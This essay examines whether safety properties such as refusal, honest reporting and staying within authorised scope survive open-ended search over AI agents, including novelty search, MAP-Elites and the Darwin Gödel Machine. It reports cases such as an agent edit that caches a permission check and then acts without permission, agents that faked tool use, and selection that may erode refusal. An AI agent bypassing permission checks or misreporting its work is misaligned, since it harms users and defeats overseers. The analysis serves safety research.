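# Whether safety properties survive selection for capability in open-ended search over AI models

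## What is being searched, what is being selected, and what it means for safety to survive

Open-ended search methods make many modified copies of a starting design, keep a large and varied collection of the results, and continue modifying those results with no fixed end point. Researchers now apply these methods to AI systems, mostly to agents built on large language models. They usually guide the search with a capability benchmark, which is a set of scored tasks. They also want the agents to keep properties that the benchmark doesn't measure, such as refusing to help with a crime. A rising score therefore doesn't establish whether the agents keep these properties over many generations of modification.

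### One turn of the loop

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. A search that starts from such an agent might go as follows.

1. Run the agent on 60 bug reports from real software projects, each with tests that decide whether a fix works. It fixes 12, so it scores 20%.
2. Change something about it. Perhaps its editing tool can only replace whole files, and the change lets it replace single lines.
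3. Run the changed agent on the same 60 bug reports. Say it fixes 15, or 25%.
4. Store the changed agent and its score next to the original.
5. Pick one of the stored agents and go back to step 2.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built and tested the Darwin Gödel Machine, which runs this kind of loop, with the agent writing the changes to its own code.

Each agent in the loop is a variant. Modification (step 2) turns a parent into a child, and a lineage is a variant and its chain of ancestors. A variant's fitness is its benchmark score, and the archive is the store. Selection is the rule for choosing which variants to keep (step 4) and which to modify further (step 5).

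Fitness and selection are easy to confuse because the simplest selection rule picks the agent with the highest fitness score. Other rules give low scorers a chance or rank agents by something else. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents by how well their descendants perform, so it would choose a mediocre agent over an excellent one if the mediocre agent's descendants did better.

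### What a modification can change

An agent of this kind consists of weights and a scaffold. The weights are the numbers inside the language model, often billions of them, that training adjusts. The scaffold is everything around the model: code, prompts, tools and memory. A search can change either.

Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the weights by showing the model new examples or rewarding it for new results. Merging produces new weights without new data by combining two or more models of the same architecture, for instance by averaging their corresponding weights. A merged model therefore has at least two parents. Editing the scaffold leaves the weights unchanged. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits only the scaffold. Its designers envision agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but they left that to future work because training a model takes so much computation. *Safety in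 Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold into memory, tools and skills, and workflow, and treats the model's parameters as a fourth place where lasting changes can occur.

The location matters for safety because a failure can lie wholly in the scaffold. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. An agent's code checks for permission before every protected action. An edit meant to save money makes the code store the answer and check again only when the version number of the permission token changes. The edited agent passes every test. Later, the service makes permissions depend on an upstream grant. Someone revokes that grant, but the token's version number stays the same, so the agent keeps acting without permission. No weights changed, and training the model to respect permissions would help little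 if the code never consulted the model about them.

Refusal is mostly trained into the weights, so it usually carries over when someone puts the same model into a new scaffold. But the scaffold controls what reaches the model, and a scaffold that breaks a job into small pieces may never show the model anything that looks harmful. Chen and colleagues draw a similar lesson from attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation, where checking one turn at a time can miss harm that an attacker assembles from acceptable fragments. A search over scaffolds therefore cannot remove what training put into the weights, but it can stop it from having any effect. A search over weights leaves a permission check in the code intact, though it may change the model's inclination to look for a way around the check.

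Scaffolds also transfer between language models. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues swapped different models into the best agent from their search, it still outscored the starting agent with those models. A permission bug in the agent's code would presumably have transferred too.

### From proof to benchmark

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes half its name from a much stricter idea. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides about rewrites, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. "Worth making" has an exact meaning. The designer gives the machine a utility function u, typically the reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

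u = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) ]

Here r is the reward at each time step, T is the end of the machine's lifetime, and E is the expectation given the machine's current state and what it knows of its environment. The machine starts out with axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its own initial code and u. A built-in searcher works through possible proofs until it finds one for a statement of this form:

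u(make this rewrite now) > u(do not make it, and keep searching)

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so a rewrite has to be better than waiting. From this, Schmidhuber concludes that accepted rewrites are globally optimal, given u and consistent axioms. The proof also covers later self-changes that the present one prepares for.

That guarantee is very strong, but it covers only u. The proof has to account for harm to bystanders only if u penalizes it; otherwise, a rewrite that harms them can pass. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine may replace its own utility function if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one. He also acknowledges that in an environment that rewards repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

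The guarantee requires rejecting any improvement that the machine cannot prove. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a general setting where programs may run for any length of time, a gate that accepts only changes with a checked proof makes no false approvals but misses infinitely many real improvements. In practice, the difficulty arises well before this theoretical limit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that the effect of giving a coding agent a new testing tool depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and nobody knows how to prove what that effect will be. They instead try the change and look at the score.

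Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber had worked on learners that judged self-modifications by their results, undoing any that had not led to faster reward. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle position, replacing the proof with a statistical certificate. If the confirmation tests are valid and the error allowances across the whole run add up to no more than a fixed limit, the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement stays below a level the user sets. This guarantee covers only improvement on a specified evaluation.

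A rising benchmark score guarantees improvement only in what the benchmark measures. Moser and colleagues prove this with a construction that requires no cheating or adversary. It has ten tasks and a benchmark with a time limit. The starting program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast at one task and unable to solve another. After five updates, it solves five tasks quickly and the other five not at all. Its score has risen at every step, from 0 to 5, so a gate that tracks the benchmark perfectly accepts every update, even though the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from ten to five. The construction proves that such a decline is possible, but doesn't show how common it is. It is also a mild case, because the benchmark tests the right tasks and merely stops too soon, whereas a coding benchmark doesn't test refusal at all.

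### What counts as a safety property

From here on, a safety property means a measurable disposition that people want from an agent whatever its task. It has to be measurable so that we can compare a child agent with its parent. It differs from skill because it matters in every task. An agent that lies about its code has a fault that would matter in any job, whereas writing slow code only makes it worse at the job it has.

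The most familiar safety property is refusing harmful requests. A tester gives the agent a set of requests for, say, working malware, and counts how many it refuses. Another is honest reporting. If the agent writes that all tests passed, a tester can check the logs to see whether it ran them. A third is staying within authorised scope, which means that an agent asked to fix one repository does not read the passwords in another.

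An ordinary coding benchmark provides little evidence about any of these safety properties. It contains no harmful requests. It scores the finished code by running its own tests, so the agent's account of the work doesn't affect the score. It usually doesn't check what else the agent touched while making the fix. Two variants with the same score can therefore differ on all these properties, and a variant can keep one while losing another.

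A measurement of this kind also needs a control for idleness, because an agent that does nothing never exceeds its scope. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separately record whether a program caused any unauthorised effect and whether it completed the work it had permission to do, so that blanket refusal is not mistaken for safety.

### Four meanings of "survive"

It is clear enough what it means for refusal to survive a change to a single model, because we can test the model before and after the change. A search produces an archive of variants, so "safety survived" could mean that it survived in the best variant, in the average variant, in every variant, or in the one that somebody finally deploys.

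In a hypothetical archive of four models, the team counts a model as safe if its refusal rate is at least 90%. D has the best coding score, but C costs far less to run, so the team deploys C. Suppose that one modification damaged refusal in either C or D.

| Variant | Modified from | Coding score | Harmful requests refused, if C is damaged | Harmful requests refused, if D is damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
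| A | (start) | 20% | 99% | 99% |
| B | A | 35% | 97% | 97% |
| C | A | 30% | 70% | 98% |
| D | C | 50% | 98% | 70% |

If C is damaged, safety survived in the best variant (D, at 98%) but failed in the deployed one (C, at 70%). If D is damaged, those two results swap. In both cases the average is 91%, which is comfortably safe, but at least one archived variant is unsafe. Four people could each truthfully report one of these results and give readers opposite impressions of whether safety survived.

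Which meaning of survival matters depends on the purpose. Researchers tend to write about the best variant. The average shows whether the population is drifting. Every archived variant matters because the search may pick any of them as the next parent, and because archives get copied and published. Only the deployed variant acts on users' files. For capability, Zhang, Hu and colleagues plot separate curves for the best score, the average score and the scores along the winning agent's lineage. They deployed none of their agents in real development work.

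The gap between the archive and the variant in use has appeared in an experiment as well as in the made-up numbers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed the permission rules partway through 48 searches, then picked a program from each archive by its stored score, which dated from before the change. In 22 of the 48 searches the chosen program was unsafe, although all 22 of those archives also held a correct program. They also describe a problem that the table leaves out, which is that if programs run between edits, a search can cause unauthorised effects along the way and still end with a safe program.

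In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that changes optimised only for benchmark performance might introduce vulnerabilities or unwanted behaviour even while the score improves. If the benchmark leaves out properties such as safety and robustness, they write, the loop "could amplify misalignment over successive generations".

"Amplify" is a stronger claim than "fail to protect". A property that nobody measures might drift up in one lineage and down in another. For it to get steadily worse, something has to push it in the same direction generation after generation. Selection could do that if less safe children tend to score higher, and modification could do it if the changes themselves tend to damage safety before selection.

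## How novelty search and quality-diversity search keep variants that score poorly

How strongly a search selects for or against a trait depends on which variants it lets reproduce. If only the top scorer reproduced, every weaker lineage would end as soon as it appeared. Novelty search and quality-diversity search let some low-scoring variants reproduce too. Both methods grew out of research on evolving simulated robots, where selecting for higher scores was sometimes a poor way to reach them.

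### When a better score leads the wrong way

A finger trap is a woven tube that grips one finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart is the obvious way out, and it tightens the tube. Pushing them together loosens it, though at first that seems to make things worse. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use this toy to explain deception. A fitness function is deceptive if its gradient, meaning the direction in which small changes raise the score, leads away from the goal. (Nobody is lying to anybody. The word describes the scoring.)

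Their main test case is a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steers the robot, using six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that act as a compass towards the goal. The search modifies the network, starting with very simple ones and adding parts over the generations. When the robot's time runs out, its fitness is

f = b − d

where d is its distance from the goal and b is a constant that keeps the score positive.

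This would work well in an empty room, but it can fail in a maze. Suppose b is 100 and the maze has a dead end that stops 20 units short of the goal. A robot that drives into the dead end scores 80. The true route starts by heading away from the goal, so a robot that has learned only the first turn of that route might finish 60 units away and score 40. Selection on fitness drops this robot, although it was the stepping stone to the goal, and breeds from the one in the dead end, whose children can improve their score only by getting closer to the wall.

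### Rewarding difference

Novelty search discards the fitness function and scores each variant by how differently it behaves from the others. For this it needs a behaviour descriptor, which is the set of measured features that decide what counts as different. In the maze, the descriptor is the spot where the robot ends up. The novelty of a variant x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

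ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the variant whose behaviour is closest to that of x, μ₂ is the next closest, and so on. The designer chooses k.

If four variants have behaviours at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line and k = 2, the variant at 10 has a novelty score of 8.5, the mean of the distances to its two nearest neighbours (8 and 9). The variant at 1 scores 1, and those at 0 and 2 score 1.5 each. The search therefore favours the variant at 10 as a parent, even if it is the worst of the four at the actual task.

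Novelty search protects a poor scorer only while it is unusual. If a child lands at 9, the point at 10 has neighbours at distances 1 and 8, and its novelty falls to 4.5. Another child at 11 reduces it to 1.

The neighbours come from the current population and from a permanent record of past variants that were novel enough when they first appeared. Lehman and Stanley call this record an archive. It stops the search from rewarding variants as novel when they repeat earlier behaviour, but unlike the archive of coding agents described earlier, it does not supply the parents, which come from the current population. *Quality Diversity for Multi-task Optimization* (Mouret and Maguire, 2020) distinguishes methods like this, where the archive steers a separate population, from methods where the archive is the population and supplies the parents.

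Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with fitness-based search on two mazes, with 40 runs of each method per maze and up to 250,000 evaluations per run. The methods differed only in the score used for selection. As a control, they ran the search with random scores. On the easier maze, novelty search and fitness-based search both succeeded in every run, but fitness-based search needed about three times as many evaluations (an average of 56,334, against 18,274). Random selection succeeded in 21 runs.

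On the hard maze, the robot has to pass through regions of much lower fitness to reach the goal. Novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Fitness-based search succeeded in three (the paper gives four in a later passage), which was no better than random selection, which succeeded in four.

They designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so this result shows that following a score can fail badly, but not how often it does. Novelty search also had a helpful descriptor, the robot's final position. Rewarding new final positions will eventually produce a robot that reaches the goal, whereas rewarding new patterns of wheel movement, for example, might not.

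Lehman and Stanley tested how much the descriptor mattered by changing it. When they described each robot only by its fitness, meaning its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end can be exactly as far from the goal as one on the right path, so once the search has found the first, the second gets no credit for novelty. Losing detail did less harm when the robots treated as identical were near each other. When Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into just 16 squares and treated robots in the same square as identical, the search took about three times as many evaluations as with the original descriptor but still did much better than fitness-based search.

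### Too many ways to be different

Novelty is easy to achieve when nothing limits it. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that a robot could leave it and drive into empty space. There, almost any small change of heading takes the robot somewhere no robot has been before, without it having to learn anything about walls. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs. Fitness-based search solved it in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference, so going back to fitness would not have helped.

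Mouret and Clune (2015) make the same criticism more generally in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, arguing that novelty search works poorly in very large behaviour spaces. I would emphasise differences that are easy to produce rather than the size of the space.

In the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley also tried a descriptor that recorded the robot's position at 200 moments (400 numbers per robot), and performance did not drop significantly. The space of possible descriptions was vast, but it was still hard for robots to do something new without learning to get around the walls.

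One reply to the complaint is minimal criteria novelty search, which looks for novelty only among variants that meet some basic requirement. For the maze with missing walls, a natural requirement would be that the robot must finish inside the maze. *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (Lehman and Stanley, 2010) proposed the method, taking the idea from nature, where every successful organism has to survive and reproduce but can do so in many ways. The requirement can be quite odd. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) describes a simulated world called Chromaria, where a creature gets offspring if it plants itself somewhere with colours similar to its own. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) later evolved mazes together with the agents that navigate them, and a single run produced a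 broad range of mazes and successful routes.

A minimal criterion gives a variant that barely passes the same standing as an excellent one. Any variant that fails has no children, even if it fell just short and one of those children would have been the breakthrough. If nothing in the starting population passes, the criterion gives the search no direction.

Novelty search ignores the task score but still favours some traits over others. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) shows that it rewards variants that move around a lot in behaviour space. This favours evolvability, roughly the capacity to produce varied descendants, although the novelty score contains no term for it.

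### Competing only with similar variants

Searching only for novelty can produce variants that are new but useless. *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) addresses this problem in simulated creatures whose bodies evolve along with the networks that control them. A search that rewards only new bodies could fill up with creatures that can't move. Rewarding speed as well creates a different problem, because some kinds of body can never be fast. An excellent ant is slower than a mediocre cheetah, so a search that compares the speed of all creatures may drop ants before they have evolved to walk as well as they can.

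Novelty search with local competition gives each creature two scores, one for how novel its body is, measured by features such as height and mass, and one for how well it moves compared with the creatures most like it. The method keeps the scores separate and ranks one creature outright above another only if the first is at least as good on both scores and better on one. A slow creature can therefore survive because its body is unusual or because it is faster than the creatures most like it.

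Because the population has a fixed size, keeping slow kinds of creature leaves fewer places for refining fast ones. Lehman and Stanley report that the fittest creatures from local competition were less fit than the fittest from global competition.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune's procedure, MAP-Elites, implements local competition by sorting variants into a grid. The designer chooses a fitness measure and a few features, then divides the range of each feature into intervals. For robots, the features might be height and weight, which gives a grid with cells such as "tall and light". Each cell holds at most one variant, called its elite.

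1. Create a batch of random variants, measure them, and put each one in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, keep the fittest.
2. Pick one of the occupied cells at random, with equal chances for all.
3. Copy its elite and modify the copy.
4. Measure the child's fitness and features. The features determine its cell, which may be a long way from its parent's.
5. If that cell is empty, store the child there. If the child is fitter than the elite already there, replace the elite. Otherwise, discard the child.
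6. Return to step 2.

Suppose cell A holds a variant that scores 80, cell B holds one that scores 35, and cell C is empty. Three children arrive.

| Child's score | Child's cell | Current elite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | C | none | kept |
| 70 | A | 80 | discarded |
| 36 | B | 35 | kept, replacing the 35 |

The search keeps a child that scores 12 and discards one that scores 70, even though 70 is about twice the score of the elite in B. Step 2 ignores fitness, so the child that scores 12 has the same one-in-three chance of being the next parent as the elites that score 80 and 36.

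The protection is narrow, though. If a child scoring 13 lands in C, the variant with 12 is gone. MAP-Elites protects a weak variant only where its niche is empty or holds something weaker still, so the choice of behaviour descriptor decides who gets protection. Take three robots:

- a tall, heavy robot that scores 80
- a tall, light robot that scores 35
- a short, heavy robot that scores 12

If the grid sorts robots by height, the two tall robots share a cell, so the search discards the one that scored 35 and keeps the short one that scored 12. Sorting by weight puts the two heavy robots in the same cell, so the search discards the 12 and keeps the 35. If the grid sorts by both, the search keeps all three. The search doesn't specifically protect a trait that the descriptor leaves out, whether that trait is weight or a safety property.

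### Lucky variants

Step 5 compares single measurements, and many tests give a different score each time. Suppose ten children land in one cell, one after another. Each would average 50 over many tests, but a single test has a standard deviation of 6 points. The cell keeps the child with the highest score, which will be about 59 on average. A later child that truly averages 55 will usually lose to it. Flageat and Cully (2023) warn in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* that MAP-Elites fills its archive with lucky variants in this way because it never retests an elite.

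Researchers measured the damage from noise on four simulated robot tasks by retesting each archived variant 512 times and taking the median. On one of the walking tasks, an archive built by MAP-Elites was worse than one built from random variants. Noise affects the descriptor as well as the fitness. A variant that behaves erratically may land in a different cell each time it is evaluated, which gives it several chances to land in a cell that is empty or holds a weak variant.

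The obvious remedy, testing every child several times before adding it to the archive, did surprisingly badly and was no better than plain MAP-Elites on two of the tasks. Flageat and Cully suggest that it excludes stepping stones. A robot that has only just started to walk will fall on many attempts, so its average score is poor, even though a reliable walker might descend from it.

Two other remedies did better. One admits a child after a single test, then retests the whole archive every generation and updates the averages. Each cell also keeps some runners-up, so one can replace the elite if its average drops. The other, called Deep-Grid, stores several variants in each cell and lets a newcomer replace any of them, whatever its score, so a variant that scored well by luck can't keep its place forever. Deep-Grid did best on three of the four tasks, and the retesting methods did best on the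 hardest one. Flageat and Cully conclude that it seems better to admit diverse variants and reconsider them later than to require proof of reliability before admitting them.

### Do weak variants have strong descendants?

The argument for keeping weak variants is that their descendants may score well. Mouret and Clune propose that the easiest way to reach a good design for one cell may be to modify the elite of a quite different cell, which they call goal switching. They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better elites than separate searches for each cell did. This result is consistent with goal switching, but it doesn't show which variants the better elites descended from.

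Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues (2020), in *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*, looked at the family trees themselves. They evolved simulated robots made of up to 20 modules, some rigid and some with a motorised joint. A robot's fitness was the straight-line distance it covered on flat ground in 20 seconds. They gave each of three methods 30 runs of 100,000 evaluations:

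- a search that selected on fitness alone
- a search that treated having an unusual body as an extra objective alongside fitness
- MAP-Elites, with a grid that sorted robots by their numbers of rigid and jointed modules

Their version of MAP-Elites did not pick parents uniformly. It favoured those whose children had been getting into the archive.

Nordmoen and colleagues traced the ancestors of every robot in each final population and placed them on the grid of body types. They counted the cells that the ancestors covered and added up the ancestors' fitness across the grid. MAP-Elites produced the best robots, and those robots had the most varied ancestors. Selecting on fitness alone gave robots far more ancestors, but of fewer kinds. The search with the extra diversity objective had a fairly diverse population, but the ancestors of any one robot were much more alike. Its different kinds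 of robot mostly did not contribute to each other's lineages.

A linear model using the two ancestry measures accounted for 91% of the variation in the best fitness (R² = 0.91). This is limited evidence that ancestry affects fitness, because one of the measures includes the ancestors' fitness, and the recent ancestors of a fast robot are likely to be fast too. The model also pools three methods that differ in more than their ancestry, so something else about MAP-Elites could have produced both the varied ancestors and the speed.

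A lineage can have diverse ancestors without having weak ones. Nordmoen and colleagues count any ancestor of a better robot as a stepping stone, and found that the ancestors in MAP-Elites were generally high performing as well as diverse. Their data support the idea that winning lineages move between kinds of body, but it is less clear how often those lineages included robots that scored very poorly.

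In a test closer to an intervention, they also moved the final populations to two harder terrains and continued each search for another 50,000 evaluations. MAP-Elites performed best on both. When they instead started all three methods from the MAP-Elites population, the methods no longer differed significantly. The starting population apparently mattered more than the method that continued the search. But the MAP-Elites population was fitter as well as more diverse when it was moved, so diversity may not fully explain its advantage.

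### Getting in and staying in

A variant has to stay in the archive for a while to have many descendants. *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) examines which variants stay, using dominated novelty search. This method, which has no grid, scores each variant by its average distance to the nearest variants that are at least as fit, then keeps the highest-scoring ones up to a fixed number. A variant fitter than all the others gets an infinite score and always stays.

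In the example of four points on a line, suppose the variants at 0, 1, 2 and 10 have fitness scores of 80, 35, 20 and 12. The method ranks each variant by its average distance to its two nearest fitter variants, or by its distance to the only fitter one if there is just one. The variant at 0 stays because no other variant is fitter. The variants at 1 and 2 get 1 and 1.5, while the variant at 10 gets 8.5 because its nearest fitter variants are 8 and 9 away. An archive with room for two therefore keeps the fittest variant and the least fit. The method repeats this ranking every generation, so a variant can lose its place in any generation.

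Calamita and colleagues recorded which children entered the archive and which were still there 1,000 generations later, using a simulated arm and two simulated walking robots. Several traits of the parents predicted entry and survival in opposite directions. The clearest example was lineage depth, the number of modifications between a parent and the founder of its line. Children of parents with deeper lineages were less likely to enter the archive but more likely to last. The number of new variants an archive admits is therefore a poor guide to which lineages will still be in it much later.

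Knowing what predicts survival did not improve the search. On one of the walking tasks, favouring parents with either long or short lineages gave results indistinguishable from picking parents at random. A mild preference for fitter parents made no difference either, but a strong one cut the total fitness of the archive by 44% when it held 1,024 variants and by 64% when it held 4,096. The fitness of the best variant hardly changed. Total fitness fell because the search stopped reaching much of the behaviour space it had covered when weak and strong variants had equal chances of becoming parents.

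## Search with archives applied to AI agents and language models

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weak variants in an archive that has no size limit and from which nothing is removed. It doesn't use a grid, a behaviour descriptor or a novelty score. Unlike in MAP-Elites, a variant doesn't have to beat similar ones to keep its place. Variants compete only over which one the search modifies next.

### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

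An iteration starts with a weighted random draw from the archive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues give an agent with score s and c children the weight

w = σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The chance of drawing an agent is its weight divided by the total weight of all agents in the draw. The draw leaves out only agents with a perfect score.

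| Score | Children | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 9 | 0.050 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.045 |

An agent that scores 20% and has no children is therefore about as likely to be chosen as a parent as one that scores 50% and has nine or ten. The count c includes only children that can still edit code, so an agent whose children are all broken keeps its full weight, and the search may keep returning to it.

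Every agent short of a perfect score has some chance of being chosen as a parent, but the chance can be small. For example, if an agent that scores 20% shares the archive with twenty agents that score 40%, and none of them has children yet, the 20% agent has just under a 1% chance of being chosen in each draw. Over 80 draws from that same archive, about the length of a full run, it has a roughly even chance of being chosen at least once.

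Next, the search usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's log, its attempted fix, the hidden tests and their results, and proposes one improvement to the agent. o1 is told to propose a change that would help on any project, not just on the failed task. Sometimes the search skips this diagnosis and assigns a goal that its designers wrote, such as reducing the number of tasks on which the agent submits an empty fix.

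The parent then implements the proposal in its own code, much as it would fix a bug in another project. It receives o1's description of the feature to build, but not the failed task.

The child is evaluated in stages. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, it first tries 10 tasks. If it shows that it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. If it then scores over 40% and ranks among the top two in the archive, it tries another 140. The strongest agents therefore get the most thorough evaluation, while a weak agent with an unlucky score keeps that score.

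Finally, the search adds the child to the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, and discards it otherwise. There is no minimum score beyond that.

### A test for editing but none for safety

In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the agents that the search generated could still edit code. The search discarded the rest, whose modifications had broken this basic ability. Because every parent has passed the admission test, such damage can't build up along a lineage.

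The search has no safety requirement for entry to the archive. If an edit makes an agent more likely to misreport its test results or read files outside its task, but leaves its editing ability intact, the agent enters on the same terms as any other. Its descendants inherit the fault unless a later edit happens to remove it.

The difference has a practical reason. Admitting an agent that can't edit code would waste draws because it can't produce children, but an agent that misreports its tests can still produce them.

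As precautions, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and limited network access, and monitored the code changes. They report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary from the company that developed the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory, adds that the changes focused solely on coding ability. The developers also checked for hard-coded answers, a risk when the diagnosing model has access to the hidden tests, and found none.

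The paper reports no safety scores for the archive, apart from a side experiment on agents that faked their tool use. Its results show how coding ability changed with the number of iterations, but not how refusal or staying within scope changed.

Reading the code changes is a sensible way to look for a deleted permission check, but a much weaker way to find changes in behaviour that no line of code describes. One improvement from the search has the agent make several attempts at a task and another model choose the best. Suppose the underlying model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, independently on each attempt. If the agent makes three attempts, all three will be refusals only 73% of the time. If the choosing model picks finished work over a refusal, the agent's refusal rate drops from 90% to 73%, and a reviewer would see only a useful coding feature. Real attempts are probably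 not independent, so the drop might be smaller, but measuring it would require testing refusals in both the parent and the child agent.

### What the ablations isolate

An ablation removes one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran three ablations on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages.

| Version | Best SWE-bench score | Best Polyglot score |
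|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy: always modify the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor: the starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always modify the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, each working child replaces its parent even if it scores worse, so this version also has no selection on score. Its 23.0% therefore shows that a chain of unselected edits improves the agent very little, and should not be read as the loss from dropping weak lineages.

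The greedy version is a better test of whether weak parents help, because it keeps the archive and changes only how the search chooses a parent. It uses the rule from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), where the search stores all earlier agents but always builds on the one with the highest utility, a mixture of benchmark score, running time and cost. A weak variant in the archive produces no descendants if the search never modifies it. Greedy choice lowered scores by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

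The reliability of these gaps depends on how much results vary between runs. The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, which explains why there are few repeats. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report repeats only for the full method on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Compared with those runs, the greedy version's 30.0% on Polyglot looks like a real shortfall. But the greedy version was run only once, so its variation is unknown, as is the full method's on SWE-bench.

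The best scores are also somewhat inflated. The winning Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of its score on the 50 tasks evidently came from luck or from a good fit to those tasks, as happens with lucky elites in a MAP-Elites archive. Its score on the full benchmark was still more than twice the starting agent's 14.2%.

In the lineage of the winning SWE-bench agent, the children at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, yet their descendants later beat every earlier agent. The greedy rule would have passed over both children, since neither was the best in the archive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues take these dips as evidence that lower-scoring agents can be stepping stones to better ones. They may be right, but we can't tell from one lineage whether the dips were necessary, because another branch might have reached the same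 features without them. A measured dip can also be random variation in the score of an agent that is no worse than its parent.

### Whether the edits were aimed at anything

A rising score suggests that the agents were learning from their failures. Rong He tested this with the public logs in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* The search picks at random which of the parent's failed tasks prompts the edit. If the diagnosis steers the edit, the child should fix that task more often than the other tasks its parent failed. Otherwise, it should fix that task about as often as the others.

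Across 145 modifications from six runs, children fixed the chosen task 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failures 11.6% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 points, so there is no sign of targeting and no firm evidence that children fixed the chosen task less often. Rong He estimates that the test had an 89% chance of detecting an 8-point advantage for the chosen task.

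The proposals help explain this. Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 responded to three different failures, from two software projects, by suggesting each time that the agent be able to edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. A typical edit in that run fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Over 39 edits, the average change in score was +1.1 points with a standard deviation of 7.2, which is too noisy to distinguish from zero.

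Selection can turn such edits into steady progress. Suppose each edit changes the true score by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The best of ten children will then be about 10 points better than the parent, and the search can continue from that child. Without selection, the gains and losses mostly cancel.

Rong He simulated this process with edits whose average effect was zero, and took the spread of effects, the measurement noise and the share of working children from the logs.

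| SWE-bench run | Best score in the real run | Median best score in simulation | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50% | 51% | 37% to 65% |
| Fixed editor | 39% | 44% | 31% to 59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23% to 27% |

The match is striking, but it would be more so if the simulation had predicted runs other than the ones that supplied its numbers. Rong He calls it a sufficiency check. Selection over edits with no average benefit would be enough to produce these curves, but a small average benefit would also fit. The run without an archive limits how large that benefit could be. Under the simulation's assumptions about noise and spread, an average gain of much more than half a point per edit would have raised that run's score above the 23% it reached.

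The greedy ablation scored 39.7%, which is within the simulated range for the full method. If the simulated spread is realistic, a single SWE-bench run of each can't show whether choosing weaker parents helped.

In the logs, the particular failure shown to o1 had no detectable influence on which failures the edit fixed. The edits were still not random in the ordinary sense. A language model wrote them, and about half produced a working agent, whereas random changes to the characters in a program would almost always break it. The test for targeting also misses edits that help with every failure equally, and an easier way to edit files might be one of these.

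The logs also contain evidence for a different reason why the fixed editor did worse. Agents that edited themselves produced working children more often, in 49% of attempts on SWE-bench against 33% for the fixed editor, but better agents did not write edits that raised the score by more. The gap in working children widened from the first half of the run to the second, as the self-editing agents rose from 43% to 55% and the fixed editor fell from 42% to 23%, perhaps because the code it was editing looked less and less like its own. The self-improvement visible in these logs is therefore in the ability to edit code without breaking it, which the admission rule tests in every generation.

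Nobody measured the agents' refusal or honesty before and after an edit, so there is no safety equivalent of the +1.1 points. We can't infer the average effect on either from an average effect near zero on coding scores.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

When a search aims for a good final agent, the quality of a parent's descendants matters more than the parent's own score. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a parent's score is a poor predictor of how good its descendants will be.

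Their search judges each agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The estimate pools every test that any member has taken:

clade score = tests passed in the clade / tests taken in the clade

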